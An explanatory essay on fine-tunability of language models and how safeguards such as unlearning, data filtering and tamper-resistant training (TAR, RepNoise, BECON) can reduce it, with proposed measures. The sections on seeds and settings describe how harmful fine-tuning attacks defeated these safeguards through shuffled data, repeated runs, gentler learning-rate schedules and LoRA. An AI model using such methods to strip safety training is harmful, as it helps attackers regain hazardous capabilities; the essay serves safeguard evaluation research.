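# Fine-tunability as a measure of model usefulness, and what safety measures do to it

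## What is fine-tunability, and how can a safety measure damage it?

Fine-tunability is how much a language model improves on a new task after a given amount of further training on a given amount of data. Many researchers call it trainability. Anyone who adapts a general model to a medical specialty, a small language or a company's own paperwork relies on it. Developers build safeguards into their models to stop people from using them to, for example, prepare an attack with a pathogen, and some of those safeguards work by making a model hard to train on certain material. They may also make the model harder to train on everything else. The usual tests of a new model would not reveal this, because they score the model as released.

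### How a model learns, and who gets to train it

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, often billions, called weights or parameters. Given some text, it uses them to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the developer starts from random weights and runs the model over trillions of tokens. At each step, a training program compares the prediction with the actual continuation, computes an error called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage.

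Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset, perhaps a few thousand questions with good answers. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the American AI start-up Thinking Machines, estimates that this takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model.

The popular cheap alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds on top:

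$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. The saving comes from the shapes. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two matrices of 4,096 by 16 hold about 131,000 between them, less than 1% as many. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and falls behind once the data exceed what the added matrices can hold.

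Who can do any of this depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Thinking Machines released one called Inkling in July 2026, with 975 billion parameters and a licence that, as IBM explains, allows developers to fine-tune it. The company advertised this fine-tunability. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), it was concentrating on customization instead of trying to beat its rivals on benchmarks. The blogger Simon Willison quotes the company's admission that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", but a good base for customization.

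In hosted fine-tuning, the customer supplies data and the provider runs the training on its own machines. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, which gives customers control over the data and the training algorithm. OpenAI long offered another, in which customers upload examples of correct responses, but it is winding the platform down, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide. OpenAI closed the platform to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new training jobs from the remaining ones on January 6, 2027.

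### The safeguards

Safety training makes a model refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as its developer intends. Typically, people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model towards the preferred answers, either through a separate scoring model (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or directly on the pairs (direct preference optimization). *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a handful of fine-tuning steps can undo this training.

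Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself from a finished model. The developer trains the model to do badly on a forget set, whose content it should lose, while changing its performance on a retain set as little as possible. Unlearning is often measured with the multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). These questions are stand-ins for hazardous knowledge, and they seem to be decent ones, since two models scored about the same on them as on 122 more sensitive questions that the researchers kept private, both before and after unlearning.

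Data filtering happens earlier, before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on dual-use biology from a pretraining corpus, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on what remained. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the corpus.

Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives changes to the weights, especially harmful fine-tuning, which strips out safeguards or teaches dangerous abilities. TAR, the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates such attacks during training and adjusts the weights until the attacks fail. Casper and colleagues report that the best safeguards of this kind have lasted several hundred steps of fine-tuning when outside researchers attacked them, and that the longer-lasting ones tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.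 The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted up to 10,000 steps.

Providers of hosted fine-tuning have further options because they control the training run. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes methods that give suspicious examples less influence during fine-tuning and others that repair the model afterwards.

### Four conditions for a good defence

A loss of fluency lowers a model's release performance, meaning its scores before any user trains it, but a loss of fine-tunability may not. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) separates the two losses by setting out four conditions for a defence.

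The condition they call resistance requires that harmful fine-tuning does not push the model past a level of harmfulness that the defender has chosen. In the strong version no number of training steps will do it, and in the weak version it takes more steps than the attacker can afford. Generalization extends this to harmful data that the defender never saw: fresh examples of the same kind of harm or, more ambitiously, other kinds. Stability says that the safeguarded model, as released, does about as well on harmless tasks as the original did. Trainability concerns what happens when somebody then fine-tunes it for a harmless purpose. In simplified notation, the condition is:

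$$E_{\text{safe}}(t_1) \approx E_{\text{orig}}(t_2), \qquad \text{where } t_1 \text{ and } t_2 \text{ differ by at most } \epsilon$$

Here $E_{\text{safe}}(t)$ is the lowest error that the safeguarded model reaches on a freely chosen harmless dataset with $t$ steps of fine-tuning, $E_{\text{orig}}(t)$ is the same error for the model without the safeguard, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. The formula means that the safeguarded model reaches about the same score in about the same number of steps. A defence can fail this test by worsening the model's final score or by making fine-tuning take much longer. The formula sets a tolerance for the steps but none for the scores, so whoever applies it must decide how large a shortfall in score matters.

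Stability compares the two models before fine-tuning and trainability compares them afterwards, so one can hold without the other. A model that no amount of fine-tuning could change would meet the resistance, generalization and stability conditions, but it would be useless to anyone who wanted to adapt it. Only the trainability condition rules out such a model, but Rosati and colleagues mark that condition as optional. The defence in their small demonstration preserved stability but not trainability.

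Later usage is looser. For example, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) judges trainability by accuracy after fine-tuning on harmless tasks, such as school mathematics problems. This measures final accuracy rather than improvement, and the two can rank models differently if the models had different accuracy before fine-tuning.

### Equal scores, unequal learning

In a hypothetical example, a veterinary clinic wants a model that turns handwritten-style case notes into database entries. It considers two models, A and B, which both answer 70% of the questions on a general benchmark and, as released, convert 20 of every 100 notes correctly. The clinic fine-tunes each model on the same 1,000 examples for 500 steps. Model A now converts 80 of every 100 notes correctly, a gain of 60 points, while model B converts 45, a gain of 25. The clinic could not have predicted this difference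 from the models' original scores, which were identical.

Suppose the clinic keeps training B. If B reaches 79 after 3,000 steps, it just learns more slowly, and the clinic has paid more for the same result. If B levels off at 50, more training on those examples will not help.

Such pairs of models exist, though the clearest cases come from ordinary pretraining choices and involve no safeguard. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that accuracy on later tasks kept rising after the pretraining loss had stopped improving, so models with equal loss were not equally useful. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) varied one pretraining setting, weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, and compared the resulting models after fine-tuning. (Plasticity is a network's capacity to keep learning after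 much earlier training.) For a one-billion-parameter model with a long pretraining run, the default setting of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best average score on six reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found something similar when they varied the length of pretraining. The benchmark scores of OLMo-1B, an open model, kept rising with more pretraining. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, however, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction-following than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The effect did not appear in a model of 7 billion parameters at up to 3 trillion tokens, so it is unclear how far it extends to larger models. These differences of a few points are enough to establish that release performance does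 not determine fine-tunability, but they do not show how much any particular safeguard changes it.

### Near and far domains

The answer may also depend on what the user wants to teach the model. If a safeguard restricts knowledge of pathogens, fine-tuning on immunology is near-domain adaptation, because immunology is harmless but shares vocabulary, facts and methods with the restricted field. Fine-tuning on economics is far-domain adaptation. Both terms are matters of degree and are relative to the safeguard. For a safeguard that restricts hacking, network administration is near and immunology is far.

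The distinction affects how reassuring a good result should be. Tamirisa and colleagues used economics to test whether a model with their safeguard could still learn harmless material. Success there is useful, but it is weak evidence about immunology, where one would expect most of the trouble. Blunt filters are one reason to expect it. The blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues includes "pathogen", and an immunology paper could easily contain that word and a second listed term.

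*RA$^2$* (2026), a paper on unlearning, separates a model's general usefulness from what it calls forget-adjacent utility, which is whether the model still gives good, harmless answers when the prompt drifts towards the removed subject, for instance through a related name or a citation. A model can lose much of this utility while remaining useful in general. The evidence is only suggestive for fine-tunability, because it concerns how a model answers and not how it learns. Still, a model that answers harmless questions badly because of the words around them does not look like a promising base for training in that field.

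### How the damage could arise

There are at least five ways in which a safeguard might reduce fine-tunability:

- Unlearning or filtering can take away knowledge on which new learning builds, so that a model with no information about how viruses enter cells must acquire it before it can make progress on vaccine design.
- A safeguard can distort internal representations, the patterns of activity that encode concepts, as circuit breaking does when it trains a model until forget-set text produces activity unrelated to what it produced before, and text from a neighbouring field may trigger some of the same scrambled patterns.
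- A defence can reshape the loss surface, the landscape of error across all possible settings of the weights, so that training becomes slow or unstable for harmless data as well as harmful data.
- Refusals can carry over into the specialised model, so that a toxicology assistant learns its subject and then declines to discuss poisons.
- The provider or the defence can limit the training process, for example by keeping the weights close to their original values, which, as Springer and colleagues observe, can also limit the model's capacity to adapt.

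These problems would have different effects. Missing knowledge should hurt mainly in near domains, and the harm should shrink as the user supplies more data, because the data can restore what the safeguard removed. A difficult loss surface could slow training on economics as much as on immunology, and more steps or a different learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) might help. With carried-over refusals, a model can learn the task well and still decline to answer, and anyone who counts only correct answers will mistake those refusals for a failure to learn.

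## Who depends on fine-tuning, and should it count as much as benchmark scores?

How much such damage matters depends on how many people fine-tune models and what they would do if they could not. Most model users don't fine-tune, but many do, and some of them have no good substitute for it.

### Who fine-tunes models

Adapted models are easiest to count on Hugging Face, a leading public site for sharing them. Hugging Face (2026) reports growing to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) cites the site's count of more than 151,000 models derived from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight model family, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day. Alibaba itself counts over 300,000, according to Fortune (2026).

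The Hugging Face count overstates fine-tuning because it includes quantizations, which are compressed copies made without further training. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) gives a better idea by sorting downloads by how each model was made. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 21% and continued pretraining (more training on large amounts of text, usually from one field) for 16%, compared with 4% for quantization. So more than a third of downloads were of adapted models, not counting those that companies fine-tune but never publish.

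Evidence from businesses is weaker. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found open-weight models "far from the norm" in large companies, though more popular in highly regulated industries. In a survey described in The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*, more than a third of companies preferred proprietary models, partly because they had few AI specialists. By contrast, Fireworks, which runs open models for other firms, says over 95% of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' data. But Fireworks sells this specialisation, so its customers are hardly typical.

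Forrester's *The market is finally making fine-tuned models happen* describes the release of custom models as "a relative trickle" across most companies and names some that release them: Harvey in law, Travelers in insurance, Optimizely in marketing, and Tech Mahindra, which tunes models for Hindi and other languages. Language work like Tech Mahindra's seems to be the exception on Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models and found that descendants tended to drift from multilingual towards English-only.

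### A hospital model and a legal model

Hospitals have a particular reason to fine-tune because privacy law makes it risky to send patient records to an outside company. Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026), in *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, tested eight open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a hospital's own machines. They used 60% of 2,083 emergency cases for training and had each model assign patients an urgency level from 1 to 5.

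As released, Qwen3-4B assigned the right urgency level to 48.1% of patients. This is barely useful, since putting every patient at level 2 would have been right for 46%. After LoRA fine-tuning on about 1,250 cases, the model got 66.0% right. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable commercial model that the researchers prompted but did not train, got 62.7%, a difference of about 14 people on a test set of about 417. When the researchers also accepted most answers that were one level too urgent, Claude led by 82.5% to 80.6%. Its lead was larger on diagnosis, where it scored 74.4% and the best fine-tuned model scored 68.8%.

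The legal example is much larger. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, introduced a model called Thomson in August 2026. *Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, explains that the company started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion parameters. It retrained the model's values, continued its pretraining on legal, news and general text, and then trained it on expert-written material and on research tasks with search tools. The final run cost less than $450,000 in computing, and the whole effort cost about $40 million. Thomson Reuters' *Thomson-1.0-Small* documents a smaller model, which the company made from Qwen3.6-35B through a similar process and released.

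| Test (scores in %) | Qwen3.5-397B, before | Thomson Large, after | Qwen3.6-35B, before | Thomson Small, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 73.0 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 74.6 |
| Legal average | 73.3 | 78.4 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Harvey's legal agent test | 70.6 | 85.7 | 69.5 | 73.4 |
| Tax average | 81.9 | 85.1 | 77.3 | 82.6 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 | 73.8 | 74.1 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 39.8 | 37.4 |
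| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 78.5 | 98.5 |

About 35% of the large model's average improvement comes from one test, political neutrality. Without it, the average gain would be 3.7 points instead of 5.5. Legal performance improved substantially but unevenly, and coding got worse in both models.

### The case for counting fine-tunability

The argument for treating fine-tunability as part of a model's usefulness runs as follows:

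1. Much of the value of an open-weight model comes from what people turn it into by further training.
2. Benchmark scores at release do not measure this.
3. A safeguard can reduce it and leave those scores intact.
4. Therefore developers who evaluate a safeguard should measure fine-tunability separately.

The download figures support the claim about value only for some models. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of the fine-tuned models in its data. A loss of fine-tunability in most of the others would affect few people, and in a closed model whose provider offers no fine-tuning, it would affect no customers. But a small loss in a popular Qwen model could carry over into thousands of models later built from it.

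The hospital results add to the evidence that release scores poorly predict performance after training. Llama-3.1-8B tied for the best urgency score among the small models as released, at 53.6%, while Llama-3.2-1B was second from last at 29.4%. After full fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.3% and Llama-3.1-8B reached 61.4%, the lowest of all eight models. Zhang and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model, so the larger Llama might have done better with other settings. Thomson Reuters' two starting models were about one point apart on Harvey's test and finished twelve points apart. The original scores didn't predict that gap, though much of it is probably due to size, since one model has over ten times as many parameters.

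Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, found the same problem in base models, which have had only pretraining. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests correlated weakly with how well the instruction-tuned versions later handled medical conversations. *No Second Run* (2026), an account of training a 30-billion-parameter model, suggests how this can happen. A developer who chases benchmark scores may mix instruction examples into pretraining too early, or reduce the variety of the model's outputs. Either can raise the score but leave less room for later improvement.

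However, the evidence is mixed. The model in *No Second Run* kept its rank among four base models after all four received identical fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also built a test that does predict later performance. It checks whether a base model assigns a higher probability to the better of two answers, and its results had a correlation of more than 0.9 with scores after instruction tuning. So the claim holds for the usual benchmarks, but perhaps not for every test that could be run before release. Still, this test predicts the final score and not the improvement, and the researchers tried it on ordinary models, so it might miss damage from a safeguard.

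The small demonstration by Rosati and colleagues already showed that a safeguard can lower fine-tunability alone. Thomson offers an example of release scores misleading in the opposite direction. When the company had retrained Qwen's values and nothing else, the score on Harvey's test fell from 70.6% to 56.3%, yet the later stages took it to 85.7%. Anyone who had judged the retrained model by its score at that point would have underrated it as a base for legal work. (To find out whether the value training cost anything in the end, one would have to put the original Qwen through the same later stages.)

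The conclusion that developers should measure both fine-tunability and benchmark scores therefore seems right for popular open-weight models. The case for weighting them equally is weaker, because most downloads are still of models that nobody has adapted, and people who do fine-tune care about the final score, which depends partly on the starting score. The weight should depend on how people use the particular model, and might be close to equal for a Qwen model.

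### Would better prompts do instead?

OpenAI has largely concluded that its customers no longer need fine-tuning. Thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models on its platform by 2024, according to OpenAI. But in an email to developers about the platform's closure, the company wrote that newer models follow instructions much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). Customers can put instructions and examples in the prompt, or use retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Modern models accept prompts long enough to hold a lot of this material. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) also concluded that good general models can transfer to medicine without medical fine-tuning.

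Direct comparisons are more mixed. In the hospital results, fine-tuning did better on urgency and prompting did better on diagnosis. These results probably understate what prompting can do, because Claude received one prompt with no worked examples or retrieval, and Anthropic had released stronger models by the time the paper appeared. *EHR-R1* (2025) reports that a 72-billion-parameter model trained on health records beat Qwen2.5-72B, a general model of the same size, in every category of a test on unfamiliar records. Qwen2.5-72B was also far from today's best general models.

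The experience of C3 AI, a software company, shows the limits of prompting more clearly. Its products rely on a private programming system that does not appear in public training data. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that models with retrieval alone passed 11% of the company's coding tests. Adding agents and tools brought the strongest commercial models to around 60%, but each response took about two minutes. C3 AI published these figures to explain why it trains its own models, so it had a reason to choose a task that suits those models. But the task is realistic, since many firms have internal systems that no public text describes.

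Even firms that invest heavily in fine-tuning use it selectively. According to Lorica, Thomson handles only 5 to 10% of the model use in CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant, which still uses commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for other work. Thomson is used mainly to read large collections of contracts, where the volume makes running costs important.

Prompting has probably removed the need for fine-tuning in many office tasks, but fine-tuning is still needed where the knowledge is private, the volume is very high or the data must stay on site. A hospital that keeps its records in house cannot send them to Claude over the internet, however good Claude is. Its realistic alternative to a fine-tuned small model may be the same model without fine-tuning, and Qwen3-4B scored 18 points lower on urgency without it.

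### Could users start from an unprotected model?

If a safeguard makes one model hard to adapt, users can pick another. Experienced teams already switch models for other reasons. Thomson Reuters changed its open starting model close to half a dozen times as better ones appeared, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters launches Thomson, its own proprietary LLM* (2026). *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* mentions that a future version of its model may use Thinking Machines' Inkling Large.

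This reply is fair when one developer adds a safeguard to one model. It is less convincing if the safeguard becomes standard, because so much fine-tuning starts from a few dozen models. Switching is also harder for a hospital with one engineer than for a company with a repeatable process and about thirty scientists and engineers to run it.

If an equally good unprotected model is available to the hospital, an attacker can get it too. The safeguard then does little harm to legitimate users but also adds little protection for the public. When the protected model is clearly better than the alternatives, both the protection and the fine-tunability it might take away are worth more.

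### Is trainability optional?

In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati and colleagues call their trainability condition optional because a defence without it would still protect against attack. This is correct about protection on the day of release. But they add that, without trainability, people who only wanted to do harmless training would face strong social pressure to undo the defence.

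This is a prediction rather than a finding, but it is plausible. A lone attacker has to remove a defence without help. If the defence also blocks thousands of ordinary users, many skilled people have an innocent reason to remove it, and one of them may publish the result. Modified copies already spread quickly. According to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, the third-largest source of derived models is Unsloth, a community account that republishes models in compressed or fine-tuning-ready form. An attacker with no special skill could download a copy without the defence from such an account.

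Poor trainability could therefore weaken resistance over time, even though the two conditions are separate in theory. This argument does not apply if a defence is too strong for anyone to remove. A developer would then have to choose between the protection and the uses it prevents, and might reasonably choose the protection if the capability is dangerous enough.

### Which fine-tuning is legitimate?

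The argument so far relies on distinguishing harmless from harmful fine-tuning. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* leaves the definition of harm to the defender and acknowledges that any definition will be contentious. Some cases are hard to classify even for people who broadly agree about what is harmful.

A vaccine group might fine-tune a model on virology papers to predict which mutations would let a virus escape existing antibodies. The group needs these predictions to update its vaccine, but someone who wanted to defeat the vaccine would need the same ones. The data and the resulting weights would be identical in both cases, and a safeguard inside an open-weight model cannot check who is using it or for what purpose. The provider of a hosted service can at least ask who the customer is and keep the fine-tuned model on its own machines.

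Security firms are in a similar position. Lorica reports that Cisco trained Llama 3.1 8B further on billions of tokens of cybersecurity text and uses the resulting model in its security products. If a firm adds reports of how attackers exploited particular flaws to the training data, the model may get better at both recognising intrusions and carrying them out. The case for allowing such training is stronger when the reports are public and the flaws are already fixed, because an attacker then gains less from the model.

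A moderation team is an easier case, though its data may look worse than either because it consists of threats and slurs. Reddit trained a model for moderation and says that it misses fewer threats as a result. Such a model has to read abuse but only has to produce a label such as "threat" or "acceptable", and learning to label abuse adds little to a model's ability to write it. A safeguard that filtered training examples by their vocabulary would block this work for almost no benefit. Checking what the model is learning to produce would work better.

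Thomson raises a different difficulty because its makers deliberately changed the model's values. They regard control over values as part of an institution's independence. After the change, the political neutrality score rose from 51.5% to 97.3%, while the score on tests with adversarial prompts fell from 95.9% to 93.4%. A safeguard that fixed the original values would have prevented both the gain and the loss, and the original developer and the customer might well disagree about which mattered more.

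Researchers measuring how much a safeguard hurts fine-tuning could separate harmless tasks, such as contract review, from tasks that some people could misuse, such as predicting viral escape. Making contract review harder to learn has no safety benefit. If a safeguard makes viral escape harder to predict, it hurts the vaccine group, but it is also doing what its developer built it to do.

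## How can a loss of fine-tunability be measured?

To find out whether a safeguard makes contract review or immunology harder for a model to learn, researchers can fine-tune two copies of the model on the same examples, one copy with the safeguard and a control copy without it. They then have to choose a measure carefully, because a safeguard that looks harmless on one measure can look harmful on another.

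### Five measures

Let $S_{\text{safe}}(t)$ and $S_{\text{ctrl}}(t)$ be the two models' scores on the task after $t$ steps of fine-tuning, so that $t = 0$ gives the scores at release. Let $b$ be the budget, meaning the number of steps the user can run.

The simplest measure is the final score at equal budget, which compares $S_{\text{safe}}(b)$ with $S_{\text{ctrl}}(b)$. In their study of weight decay, Han and colleagues fine-tuned models on twelve tasks and took a higher final score as a sign of greater plasticity. *No Second Run* also judged unfinished versions of its model partly by their performance after a small amount of fine-tuning. Users probably care most about the final score, but it mixes what a model learned during fine-tuning with what it already knew.

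Retained gain compares improvements instead:

$$R(b) = \frac{S_{\text{safe}}(b) - S_{\text{safe}}(0)}{S_{\text{ctrl}}(b) - S_{\text{ctrl}}(0)}$$

At 100%, the safeguarded model improved exactly as much as the control did.

A third option is to fix the score and compare the cost of reaching it. If $T(s)$ is the smallest number of steps at which a model reaches score $s$, the cost ratio is:

$$C(s) = \frac{T_{\text{safe}}(s)}{T_{\text{ctrl}}(s)}$$

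One can count training examples instead of steps, which suits a hospital with enough computing power but few labelled cases.

The area under the learning curve, divided by the budget, is the average score over the whole of training:

$$A(b) = \frac{1}{b}\int_0^b S(t)\,dt$$

The average score over a fine-tuning run distinguishes models that improve early from models that improve late, even if they finish with the same score. For example, two models might both rise from 40 to 70 in 500 steps, with one reaching 68 by step 100 and the other only 45 by step 400. If the scores move in straight lines between those points, the averages are 66 and 45.5. Anyone who may have to stop training early would want the first model.

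Finally, fine-tuning can damage abilities that have nothing to do with the task. Thomson's coding score fell as its legal score rose, with no added safeguard to blame, so the control is needed here too. If $U$ is the score on unrelated tasks, the extra forgetting that comes with the safeguard is:

$$F(b) = \big[U_{\text{safe}}(0) - U_{\text{safe}}(b)\big] - \big[U_{\text{ctrl}}(0) - U_{\text{ctrl}}(b)\big]$$

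### A worked example

In this invented example, a control model's score rises from 40 to 70 in 500 steps, and researchers compare the control with two safeguarded versions of the same model.

| | Score at release | Score after 500 steps | Gain | Retained gain | Steps to reach 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40 | 70 | 30 | 100% | 500 |
| Safeguard X | 40 | 61 | 21 | 70% | 1,500 |
| Safeguard Y | 30 | 65 | 35 | 117% | not tested |

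Safeguard X takes away 30% of the gain from a user who can run only 500 steps. A user who can run 1,500 steps reaches 70, but needs three times as many steps as without the safeguard. Both descriptions are correct, but either one alone would mislead some readers. A report also has to state the step budget, because retained gain changes with it. If the control would reach 74 after 1,500 steps, the retained gain of X at that budget is 30 out of 34, or 88%.

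Safeguard Y shows why gain alone is a poor measure. After fine-tuning, the model with Y scores five points below the control, yet its retained gain is 117%, which on its own would suggest that the safeguard helps the model learn. Y took away ten points before fine-tuning began, and some of the larger gain may just be the model recovering them. Counting errors instead of correct answers shows no advantage for Y, since errors halved both with Y (from 70 to 35) and in the control (from 60 to 30). A report therefore needs to include the starting score, the final score and the gain.

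Retained gain also becomes meaningless when the control barely improves. If the control goes from 93 to 94 and the safeguarded model from 93 to 93.5, the retained gain is 50%, but the two models differ by only half a point, which could easily be chance.

### Which model is the right control?

The formulas require agreement on what the control is. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* shows how much the choice of control matters. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B a defence called BECON, meant to slow down training on harmful data, and then fine-tuned the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with no harmful examples mixed in. They compared the result with a different control in each of two experiments.

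| Model before fine-tuning | GSM8K accuracy after fine-tuning (%) | BECON's score compared with this model |
|---|---|---|
| With BECON | 15.97 | |
| With plain safety training | 12.23 | 3.74 points higher |
| Non-immunized | 18.17 | 2.20 points lower |

The defence seems to improve harmless learning by almost a third compared with plain safety training, but the result is 12% worse than the non-immunized model's.

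This comparison depends on the two experiments having used the same settings, and the appendix suggests that they largely did. The first experiment imitates a hosted fine-tuning service and the second an open-weight release, but the second keeps the first one's fine-tuning settings (LoRA with rank 32, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and 20 passes through the data) unless the paper says otherwise. The main stated difference is that the first experiment averages three runs and the second uses one. This makes it odd that BECON scores 15.97 in both. The match may be a coincidence, or the researchers may have copied the figure from one experiment to the other, so it is unclear how many runs produced the 18.17.

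The paper also calls the non-immunized model the base model, which suggests that it had no added safety training. If so, plain safety training probably lowered accuracy on this task by about six points, and BECON, which includes its own safety training, lowered it by about two. That would be a fairly good result for BECON, but it wouldn't show that BECON helps models learn mathematics. The tables give accuracy only after fine-tuning, so readers can't tell from them how much of each gap existed before.

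A provider that will train its model to refuse harmful requests anyway should compare BECON with plain safety training to see what BECON adds. A user who wants to know how much fine-tunability is lost to protection in total needs a comparison with the untreated model. A study that used only a safety-trained control would miss any loss that the two treatments share, so researchers should ideally report both comparisons.

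### Seeds and settings

A gap of two or three points also means little unless repeated runs of the same experiment differ by less than that. Fine-tuning involves random choices, mainly the order of the training examples, and a number called the random seed determines them.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested two defences, TAR and RepNoise, and showed that a single run can be badly misleading. RepNoise pushes a model's internal representations of harmful examples towards random noise. Its original test always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues kept the model, data, code and settings the same, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model about as harmful as an undefended one. In TAR's original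 evaluation, two attacks failed completely and a third recovered part of the removed knowledge, scoring about 45% on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. When each of these three attacks was run five times, its best score was above 60%, close to the original model's score.

The random seed can change which of two defences looks safer. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, one attack on RepNoise produced harmful answers to 15.74% of test prompts with the first seed, 44.35% with the second and 36.91% with the third. The figures for BECON were 27.47%, 24.61% and 24.57%. RepNoise did better than BECON only with the first seed, so a test that used that seed alone would have ranked RepNoise as safer.

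These experiments measured harmful fine-tuning, but there is no obvious reason why the results of harmless fine-tuning on the same models would vary less. The worst case matters for safety because an attacker can repeat an attack until it works. A study of harmless learning should instead report the average and the spread, since a hospital that fine-tunes a model once or twice will get something closer to the average result.

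Training settings affect the result at least as much as random seeds. TAR held up in some runs because the first few training steps changed the weights so much that they ruined the model. Qi and colleagues avoided this by raising the learning rate gradually over 100 steps instead of 30 and lowering it towards the end, and the attack then worked consistently. Switching from the defence's own training code to a widely used public program also made attacks more reliable.

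An ordinary user could run into the same problem if a safeguard makes the first steps of fine-tuning unstable for all data, including harmless data. A researcher who fine-tunes both models with the settings that work best for the control would find a large loss of fine-tunability, but one who tries a slower start might find almost none. Researchers should therefore search for the best settings separately for each model, with the same number of attempts for each, and choose among them using examples kept out of the final test. This is established practice elsewhere in machine learning. *Not All Models Are Equal* (2022), which is about predicting which pretrained model will do best on a new dataset, uses the best score after such a search as the ground truth for predictions.

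Research on defences often doesn't vary the fine-tuning hyperparameters. The BECON paper used one default configuration for all its fine-tuning datasets, and suggests that this may be why a rival defence, Booster, beat BECON on GSM8K with three older models. The hospital comparison of eight small models also used a single learning rate. Han and colleagues did vary the learning rate, batch size and weight decay during fine-tuning, and their conclusion about pretraining held.

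However, a search can also hide a real burden on users. If a safeguarded model matches the control only after someone has tried 40 configurations, a company with one engineer may never find a configuration that works. It would be useful to publish two results for each model, one with common default settings and one after a search. The difference between them indicates how much skill and computing the safeguard requires from users.

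### Tasks and training methods

Fine-tunability has to be measured on tasks where the model has room to improve. According to *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), the standard tasks in research on harmful fine-tuning are GSM8K, SST-2 (labeling film reviews as positive or negative) and AG News (sorting news stories into four categories). In the BECON experiments, Llama-2-7B with five different treatments scored between 91.7% and 93.2% on SST-2 after fine-tuning, and between 9.2% and 16.3% on GSM8K. SST-2 is too easy to reveal much about a safeguard, because almost any model reaches the low nineties. A better task would be something the model cannot do before training, such as writing code in a company's private programming system.

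None of the three standard tasks is close to anything a safeguard restricts, either, so a study needs a task near the restricted domain, such as immunology, as well as one far from it.

One dataset per field is probably too few. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses train-before-test, a method in which researchers fine-tune every model on a task before comparing them, so that no model has an advantage from earlier training on the task. The paper warns that the results depend heavily on the training data. The same base model can perform quite differently after supervised training on different reasoning datasets. Sometimes the official training data does not match the test. For example, the training data for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, focuses on reading comprehension. In fields such as clinical decision-making, experts would have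 to write the training examples, which is expensive.

The training method can also change the result. In the TAR paper, full fine-tuning recovered only part of the removed knowledge, while LoRA with otherwise identical settings largely broke the safeguard. A defence that affects the two methods so differently on harmful data might also do so on harmless data. Users rely on both methods, so a study should cover both.

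The measurement should also cover reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. This can only strengthen answers that the model already gives at least occasionally. If a safeguard makes the model refuse every toxicology question or garble its answers, there are no good answers to reward. Supervised training might still work, because it supplies the correct answers directly. The share of questions for which at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct, one of the measures Han and colleagues used, could give an early warning of this problem.

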